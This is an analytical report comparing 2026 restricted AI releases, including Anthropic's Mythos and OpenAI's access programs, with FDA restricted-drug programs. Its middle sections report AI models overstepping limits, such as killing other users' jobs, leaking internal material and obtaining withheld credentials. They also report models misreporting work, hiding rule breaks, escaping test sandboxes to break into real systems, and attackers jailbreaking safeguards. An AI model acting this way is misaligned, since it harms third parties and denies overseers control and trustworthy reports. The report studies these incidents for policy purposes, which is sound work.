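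When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in this program, and only a set of US organizations could use the model. By November, life sciences organizations could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Members get safeguards suited to professional biology research, and the other safeguards stay in place. Likewise, a security firm in the cyber program cannot use Mythos for advanced biology. The FDA's programs are also specific to a drug and its listed risks, so certification to prescribe lenalidomide does not let a doctor prescribe every other restricted drug.

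### Thirty days of records

On June 9 Anthropic began to require that it or its cloud partners keep all prompts to and answers from Mythos-class models, including the public Fable models, for 30 days. Many businesses had previously used Claude under contracts that allowed no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work, and each may look harmless alone.

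Automated systems scan the stored conversations. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can read those the systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic has promised not to train models on data kept under this rule.

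Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the rule, the Fable and Mythos versions of 5, 5.1 and 5.2. But eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models for internal work without retention, and organizations in the Cyber Verification Program that already had a no-retention arrangement can keep it for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic therefore has no stored conversations to search for some users of its least restricted model, although the classifiers still screen their requests as they arrive.

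Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of flagged conversations, which Anthropic normally requires for its cyber program. For now, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join.

Anthropic plans to replace the exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it is introducing in phases from fall 2026. Customers will store the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control, and automated systems will scan it there. By default, customers will carry out any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets and patient records, but the first person to investigate an employee's misuse of the model may be a colleague.

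Keeping records for thirty days is long enough to catch an attack that involves many requests in quick succession, but it may be too short to trace the source of a break-in that the victim discovers months later, unless Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation at the time. The natalizumab registry kept its infusion records for years. Anthropic's records contain what a user asked and what the model answered, but not necessarily what the user did next, a gap similar to that in a drug registry without patients' diagnoses.

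### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI named the first organizations in its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, on April 16, nine days after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that defenders should have broad access, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI also gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

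OpenAI now takes applications for access for advanced cybersecurity work under the name Daybreak. Businesses and individual practitioners can join, but they must identify themselves, describe their professional use and be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI uses them together with its other cyber safeguards.

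OpenAI offers two levels of access for biology. Vetted organizations can use its general models for biology research, and those that need its most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. Under the contract for the first level, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a customer may use the program only for the research described in its approved application. In the contract, OpenAI also asks about the customer's procedures for reporting misconduct, its controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access.

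Customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access to OpenAI within 24 hours, the same deadline lenalidomide pharmacies have for reporting a suspected pregnancy. Monthly tests make a pregnancy hard to hide, but a company may never notice that an employee has misused a model, and if it does, it has some reason not to report it.

OpenAI can suspend or end access at its own discretion, without a refund. If use of a customer's credentials breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. This liability gives customers a financial reason to supervise their staff. Few of the drug programs directly gave prescribers such a reason. The liability could also deter small laboratories that cannot afford it.

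OpenAI is trying to avoid Anthropic's dispute with customers over stored data. In August it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests without ending a customer's no-retention arrangement. OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This signal might be enough to suspend an account, but it would give investigators less information than the conversations themselves.

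In April 2025, Google also used selective access, offering Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organizations for research. Google also distributes Anthropic's models through its cloud service, a role closer to a specialty pharmacy's than a drug manufacturer's. Members of the Cyber Verification Program who use the models there must accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

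### The rules beside their drug counterparts

The table compares the main parts of a strict drug program with the AI companies' published terms. The OpenAI column draws mainly on the company's biology contract and the Daybreak application.

| Element | Drug programs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Prescribers and pharmacies train and enroll | Identity check, stated security controls and, in higher tiers, proof of relevant work | Identity, affiliation and professional purpose |
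| Enrollment | Some programs enroll every patient | Individuals, or an organization whose administrator adds users | Organizations for biology, and also individual practitioners for cybersecurity |
| Approved use | The label, though doctors can often prescribe outside it | Work allowed in the tier, on the organization's own systems unless it has further approval | For biology, only the research in the approved application |
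| Checks at each use | For lenalidomide, a pregnancy test and authorization for each supply | Classifiers screen requests | Cyber safeguards operate alongside the vetting |
| Follow-up | Reports of specified harms, and sometimes a registry | 30 days of conversations, with exemptions; no routine reports on harm to others | Biology customers report suspected misuse within 24 hours; no routine reports on harm to others |
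| Independent evaluation | FDA reviews the manufacturer's assessments | Outside groups tested Fable 5's safeguards; the cyber rules include no outside audit of the program | Two government bodies received GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing; the biology terms include no outside audit of the program |
| Removal of access | The manufacturer can remove prescribers or pharmacies that break the rules | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access after a policy violation | OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion |
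| Criteria for ending restriction | FDA judges whether the program is still necessary, with scheduled assessments | Safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse"; no numerical threshold in the launch announcement | None in the biology terms |

AI developers can check individual uses more closely than pharmacies can. They can screen requests as they arrive and refuse them within seconds, whereas a pharmacy checks a lenalidomide patient once a month and cannot see whether she shares her capsules. But a classifier uses only the text of the conversation, and the danger often depends on facts outside it, such as who owns the computer under attack. A lenalidomide patient's pregnancy test measures the relevant condition more directly.

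Independent evaluation is more limited. The government institutes and hired testers examined what the models could do and how well the safeguards worked. An audit of an access program would instead measure how many applicants the company approved by mistake, how many approved users broke the rules, and how quickly the company removed them. Drug manufacturers often gave FDA poor answers on such points, but FDA could demand answers and publish its criticisms. Neither AI company's terms commit it to publishing comparable figures.

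Anthropic partly applied its condition for ending a restriction. In April it said it hoped to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, and in June it judged that the new classifiers met this standard for Fable 5. Anthropic made this decision itself, although it stood to profit from the release. The US government overruled the decision within days.

### Government control of releases in 2026

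The White House issued an executive order on AI releases on June 2. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), the order outlined a voluntary 30-day process for reviewing highly capable models in advance. Models that met certain benchmarks would become "covered frontier models", and their developers would work with the government and selected partners to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials still had to develop the benchmarks, which might be classified.

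Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no dependable record of which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for all customers. By contrast, FDA can tighten a restriction for patients who can become pregnant without stopping men's treatment, because restricted drug programs already record which patients are in each group.

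The public learned the government's reasons mostly from the press. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. The immediate trigger was apparently a jailbreak reported by Amazon, which officials feared could give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities.

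The withdrawal lasted until July 1. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval. This group was narrower than the one it had announced a month earlier, which included partners in more than 15 countries. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

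The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Transformer argued that the June 12 directive created a licensing system in practice, and Lawfare's title makes the same judgment. Transformer supported giving government the power to block dangerous models, but objected that officials had acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and under export laws written for another purpose. It also noted that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which made it hard to tell a safety decision from a punishment.

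If officials had good evidence that a public model could help attackers break into government systems, there was a case for acting quickly and explaining later, because publishing the details could have made matters worse. Natalizumab's makers also suspended sales quickly, but they disclosed the infections, and researchers then estimated the risk. The public has no comparable account of what the jailbreak could do or why the models were safe to restore. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government was still withholding details of the voluntary system.

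Export controls also work only while the developer runs the model. Forrest notes that action after release may fail if a model is open source or if its weights, the numbers that make it work, are known. The government could shut off Fable 5 because every request passed through computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled.

### Who gets in

A company with early access to a model like Mythos can repair its software before its competitors know about the flaws in theirs. If it sells security services, it can also offer customers something its rivals cannot. One complaint about restricted releases is therefore that developers are deciding which of their users get a competitive advantage.

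OpenAI's first list shows why the choice matters. Of the 17 companies it named, eight were large American banks or investment firms. The list also included the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, whose shares had fallen after Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos in March, because investors feared that AI would replace traditional security products. Shares in SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable had fallen for the same reason, but OpenAI did not name those four. They may also have had access, since OpenAI did not present the list as complete, but a security company that was left out would have had reason to worry.

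Anthropic also competes in this market. It sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, while other security companies need its approval to build Mythos into their own products. Celgene was in a similar position when generic drug companies needed its permission to buy samples. This does not mean Anthropic has used its position to hold back rivals. In August it invited security companies to build Mythos into their products and said it was already working with several.

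Anthropic's main answer is that it chose the Glasswing partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. A flaw in software that 100 million people depend on is more urgent than one in a small company's website, and fixing it protects people who have never heard of Mythos. The rule is sensible when only a few organizations can have access, but it favors large companies and does less for organizations whose specialized software nobody else will check.

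Both developers also fund smaller defenders. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, after donating $4 million to open-source security organizations. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits, with the security companies Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits among the first recipients. The credits pay for use of each developer's own models, so they bring in customers as well as helping defenders.

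Anthropic's move from selecting partners to taking applications may be the strongest answer. Since October, security teams have been able to see what evidence they need and how long a decision should take. Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, far more than it could select individually. The published criteria still favor established firms. Even an excellent testing company founded six months ago would need an accreditation, a recent CVE credit or similar proof to qualify for Red Team Access.

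For much of the year, foreign organizations had less certainty about access. Some joined Glasswing in June, but Mythos 5.1 was at first available only in the United States while Anthropic negotiated wider access with the government. The October rules for the Cyber Verification Program do not mention a nationality requirement.

A rejected applicant can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. The rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Generic drug companies were in much the same position until the CREATES Act let them sue for samples.

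## What has been observed in restricted AI releases

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. Much of what outsiders know about the model's behavior comes from that period. Since then, partners have reported the software flaws they found with it, and people have used it without permission.

### Reckless actions in internal use

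Before Anthropic let its staff use the model widely, a small team spent 24 hours on about a dozen quick assessments to check whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems. The team saw some worrying tendencies, such as the model claiming to have done work it had not done. It found no sign of hidden goals and recommended going ahead.

In the weeks that followed, staff saw "a few dozen" significant incidents, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In most of them, the model took drastic measures to finish a task. When a researcher asked it to stop one test job on a shared server, it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. It posted internal technical material on a public website against a user's wishes. It obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it. In a few cases it broke a rule and then tried to hide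 it. Nearly all the incidents, including the most severe, involved earlier versions, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response.

Anthropic used an automated system to review records of the model's work afterward and set an upper limit on how common each behavior was. For most behaviors, the table gives the rate per completion, meaning a single response from the model, and a long task can involve many completions.

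| Behavior in internal use | Reported frequency |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a flaw in test software and reporting it as a discovery | Below 0.0002% of completions, with no clear case in the final version |
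| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Clear cover-ups | Below 1 in 1,000,000 coding sessions, with no clear case in the final version |

Unlike spontaneous reports about drugs, these figures have a denominator, but they include only what the automated system detected in the work of one company's staff. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common in other settings.

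The 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviors. Anthropic explains that its automated tests imitate very long tasks poorly, and that a small group of testers tries fewer kinds of work than a whole company does. Rarity also made behaviors easy to miss, because one that occurs once in 500,000 completions has only a 2% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000.

Outside partners in a small trial reported no serious incidents either. That is weak evidence, because it depended on partners noticing and mentioning problems. Anthropic's automated system, like Inman's plan for monitoring new drugs, did not depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

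For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports rare attempts to work around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure and the earlier one are both upper limits, so comparing them cannot establish whether the behavior has become less common.

### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The tests were supposed to simulate hacking without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. One of the three models involved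 was Mythos 5.

That is about 1 run in 23,500, but this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers told the models to break into something and ran them without the public versions' safeguards.

The delay in detection is more informative. The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe.

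Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case. The UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

Anthropic found the first three incidents itself, but only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers to him suggested its systems would ever have caught them.

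Anthropic could review its past tests because it had kept the records, but it keeps most customers' conversations with Mythos-class models for only 30 days. If a model did something similar while working for a customer and no system flagged it, Anthropic would have no record to search three months later.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May 22, six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

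Anthropic gives more detail about its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by May 22 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
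| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked for the model's findings directly.

Nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws, of all severities, that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

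The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few flaws had been patched and suspected a problem with the data. He also objected that Anthropic expected readers to trust it without details. Timing partly explains the low number of patches. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw is made public, and barely half that time had passed for even the project's earliest reports. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws already patched, so it probably understates the usual wait.

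Schneier's complaint about details is harder to answer. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details. But without them, outsiders could not check the partners' total of 10,000 flaws, and Anthropic did not say how many of those the partners had fixed.

Finding flaws was no longer the main obstacle. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They worked faster than the open-source volunteers largely because they were repairing their own code. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

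Nobody appears to have measured how much harm the project prevented. Anthropic mentions one case, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. To estimate the number of attacks prevented, researchers would need to know how many of the repaired flaws criminals would otherwise have found and used. One flaw the model found in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and it might have stayed unnoticed or been among the first that attackers found once they had a similar model.

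Even a good estimate would mostly measure the value of the model, not the restriction, since the partners could have found the same flaws if the model had been public. The restriction gave them a head start over attackers. The value of that head start depends on how soon attackers would have used a public Mythos and how many flaws the defenders had repaired by then.

### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

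Drug regulators call it diversion when a restricted product reaches people outside the approved group. This reportedly happened with Mythos Preview. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

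Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in its August Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) summarizes that account. After an outsider tipped off the company in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at firms that label training data had used its models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two weeks, included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It concluded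 that nobody had taken the model's weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, the involvement of a vendor and the two weeks of access match, but The Next Web does not make that connection.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. But these users came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have kept them out, just as certifying doctors does not stop someone from stealing a drug at the factory. Anthropic learned of the problem from a tip rather than its own monitoring.

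The Risk Report disclosed a larger failure on the systems where contractors rate Claude's answers. The classifiers for biological weapons did not run there from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' screening was too weak to keep out a dangerous person.

To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse.

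This is one of the few cases where Anthropic has published both the number of misuse cases and the size of the group. By the rule of three, no cases among 50,000 people would mean a rate of at most about 1 in 17,000. This limit assumes the review would have caught every case, and it applies only to people like these contractors. After the discovery, Anthropic raised its February assessment of this risk from very low to low and wrote that there might be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

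In June, the government ordered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended after a reported weakness in safeguards. Anthropic said the abilities exposed by the weakness were widely available from other models.

### Misuse of models open to everyone

Developers' threat reports describe misuse of AI systems that almost anyone can sign up to use. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. That November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024.

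Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. A group whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian espionage used Claude in operations involving more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Other users ran fake dating apps to defraud people or built surveillance systems to identify dissidents.

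Nearly all of this involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was an illicit attempt to copy its abilities. The safeguards and the vetting may both have helped, but Fable was public for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos had far fewer users, most of whom Anthropic had chosen for their trustworthiness.

The reports are not enough to settle the matter because Anthropic selected the most notable cases and did not give rates. The yellow cards have the same limitation, but the number of cases in these reports depends on how hard the developer looks and what it decides to publish.

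A preview restricted to vetted companies would not have revealed most of these harms, since spies and extortionists would rarely be among its users. Stolen accounts are a partial exception. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. If the key had belonged to a Glasswing partner, the preview could have revealed this kind of misuse, provided someone noticed it.

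Glasswing would also have missed harms that involve no malice. Anthropic's terms limited Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so the partners' experience provides almost no evidence of how it would affect a lonely teenager or someone seeking medical advice. Anthropic still ran tests on such conversations, but considered the tests less relevant to a small release and put the results in an appendix.

The preview was better suited to finding problems that well-meaning professionals run into during long technical tasks. Even for these problems, Anthropic found most of the known incidents among its own employees, whose work it could monitor closely.

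### Who has to report AI incidents

California and the European Union both require some developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. In Europe, the AI Act sets the basic duty, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies that sign it can comply.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
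| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What they report | Deaths or injuries from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
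| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Number of users or uses | Not required | Not required |

Under SB 53, a developer must also warn an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The California definition is so narrow that the contractors' use of Mythos Preview would probably not have qualified, because nobody took the weights and nobody was hurt. The break-ins during testing would probably not have qualified either, since the law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Some of the cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview come closer to qualifying as deception, but a developer has to report deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code covers serious breaches even if nobody is injured, so it is more likely to apply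 to incidents like these.

An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymized summary every year. The summary may show how many incidents developers reported, but without usage figures, readers will not be able to tell whether reports rose because models became more dangerous or because people used them more.

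Under the European code, a report should cover much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the developer's response and an analysis of the cause. It should also describe any related patterns the developer noticed while monitoring the model. These can include totals of near misses, which could provide early warning.

Several researchers have proposed wider reporting systems modeled partly on medicine. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, Stanford University, 2025) argues that governments need reports from real use because tests before release cannot anticipate every harm. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary reports and a channel for the public. Each report would describe the type of incident, the severity of the harm, the people affected, the technical details and the circumstances.

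These proposals would collect reports of many incidents that SB 53 leaves out, including harms that only the victim notices. But like the yellow card system, they focus on individual cases rather than on counting everyone exposed. Dolin and colleagues' plan for continuous statistical monitoring of medical AI comes closer to such a count.

The missing number is easier to get for an AI model than for most drugs, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers, or through a cloud partner, can count requests to it.

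### What developers have not published

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it had rejected from its access programs, how many approved users had lost access, or how many had misused a model. The closest available evidence is Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking with Mythos. Calculating a limit on the rate of such misuse would require the number of vetted users and an estimate of how much misuse Anthropic's monitoring would miss, and Anthropic gave neither. If 10,000 people had used the model and the monitoring was certain to catch every offender, for example, the rate would be below about 1 in 3,300.

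Casar complained of similar gaps. He had asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized environment, and whether the company had told the government or anyone affected. He wrote that Anthropic did not address the question in its reply. The company also did not fully explain which incidents staff must report to its leaders or to the authorities.

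Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an outside group, wide access to records and staff for its investigation of the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers the company's tests, not its vetted customers. According to The Next Web, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can order an outside audit of the Risk Reports but had not done so by August.

Anthropic also removed one incident from the August report entirely. It had asked a copy of Mythos 5 to check the draft for omissions. The model wrote that this incident was among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models behave, and that the company could have published a general description of it. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

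Even a count of how many users had their access revoked would be useful. In the fast-acting fentanyl program, the lack of any reported removals became evidence of weak enforcement once it could be compared with insurance records. Outsiders cannot make a similar comparison for the AI programs because they have neither the number of users removed nor an independent record of what approved users did.

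## Which lessons from drugs apply to AI models

Restricted drug programs and restricted AI releases use similar tools to address different dangers. Some of the differences make restriction more valuable for AI models than for drugs, while others make it less reliable or limit how long it can work.

### Harm to outsiders

Most restricted drugs mainly endanger the patient. Someone taking clozapine has her own reasons to get blood tests, and her doctor will probably notice if she becomes ill. But when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the victims have no connection with the developer and may never learn that a model was involved. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a related distinction between the organizations that use an AI system and the people they use it on, who often have far less power.

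The case for restricting access is stronger for AI models than for most drugs because a model's user can harm other people. Patients can accept a risk to themselves in return for treatment, but users cannot accept a risk on behalf of others, and they have less reason to be careful when others would be harmed. Thalidomide and isotretinoin are the closest drug examples because they can harm a fetus, and the FDA restricts both heavily.

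A restricted release measures harm less well for an AI model than for a drug. A drug registry enrolls the people who might be injured, but the people at risk from an AI model are often not its registered users. The developer therefore needs another source to learn about victims, such as firms that investigate computer break-ins.

Refusing access can hurt outsiders too. If a doctor gives up on clozapine because of the paperwork, the patient and his family bear most of the loss. If a developer turns away the volunteers who maintain popular software, its users stay exposed to flaws the volunteers could have fixed.

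### Users who try to defeat the safeguards

Few patients try to get around a drug program's restrictions. Some patients bought isotretinoin online and some doctors took bribes from Insys, but many of the failures came from skipped tests, missing forms and careless prescribing. People who misuse AI models look for the weakest point in the safeguards and can tell others about it.

A check that misses 1% of dangerous cases would be excellent for a drug, since it would prevent 99% of the harm. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of an attacker's attempts, each independently of the others. An attacker who tries 500 phrasings of a request has a 99% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 18%. The attacker could open another account, but vetting makes each new account slow and expensive to get.

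Determined attackers are therefore a reason to combine safeguards with vetted access rather than rely on safeguards alone. They also make past results a poorer guide to future risk. The rate of a drug's side effects usually stays about the same from year to year, but misuse of a model can jump the day someone publishes a jailbreak.

Some models have much weaker safeguards than others. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers published these results for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

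### Models replaced within months

Lenalidomide is the same molecule today as when the FDA approved it, but AI models are replaced quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released three successors by November 9. At that pace, nobody could study a single model the way researchers studied natalizumab, using about 11 years of infusion records to find a safer dosing schedule.

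Models also change after release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and that it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but incident reports about an AI model may cover several versions with different risks.

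This weakens the case for long registries and slow reviews of a single model, and strengthens the case for collecting evidence intensively during the first weeks, if the preview lasts that long. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30 and released it to the public 13 days later, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is too short to reveal a security flaw that attackers discover months later.

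Some evidence remains useful when the model changes because it concerns the access program, which can stay much the same. A developer can learn how many bad applicants its vetting lets through, how often its monitoring catches misuse, and whether customers report problems.

### How much time a restriction buys

The FDA's restrictions on a drug also cover its generic versions, but no similar rule binds an AI developer's rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews did not yet cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

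A restriction on one model therefore protects the public only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. For Mythos Preview, that took less than five months. On August 14, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company then published them. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start.

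Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models in several ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests and compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cybersecurity tests from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also calculated an average gap for general ability, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different general index.

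| Source | What it measured | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of two leading open models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at its release, 93 days by December 3 |

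The two estimates for hacking are closer than they look. Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. If he had counted from their release, the gap would have been about five months, which is within AISI's range. Such an estimate grows by a day each day until the next strong open model comes out, and then it drops. That can happen often. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for hacking in June, NIST found Kimi K3 ahead of it in July, and GLM-5.3 had taken the lead by September.

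The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, possibly because developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch's hacking index (160 against 165), so it may not have caught up completely.

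A developer planning a restricted release of a model with strong hacking skills should therefore expect a head start of about four to seven months, and perhaps less. A rival's closed model can shorten this further. In April, AISI found large jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the developer of a closed model can still block dangerous requests, so releasing it shortens the head start less than publishing the weights of an equally capable model would.

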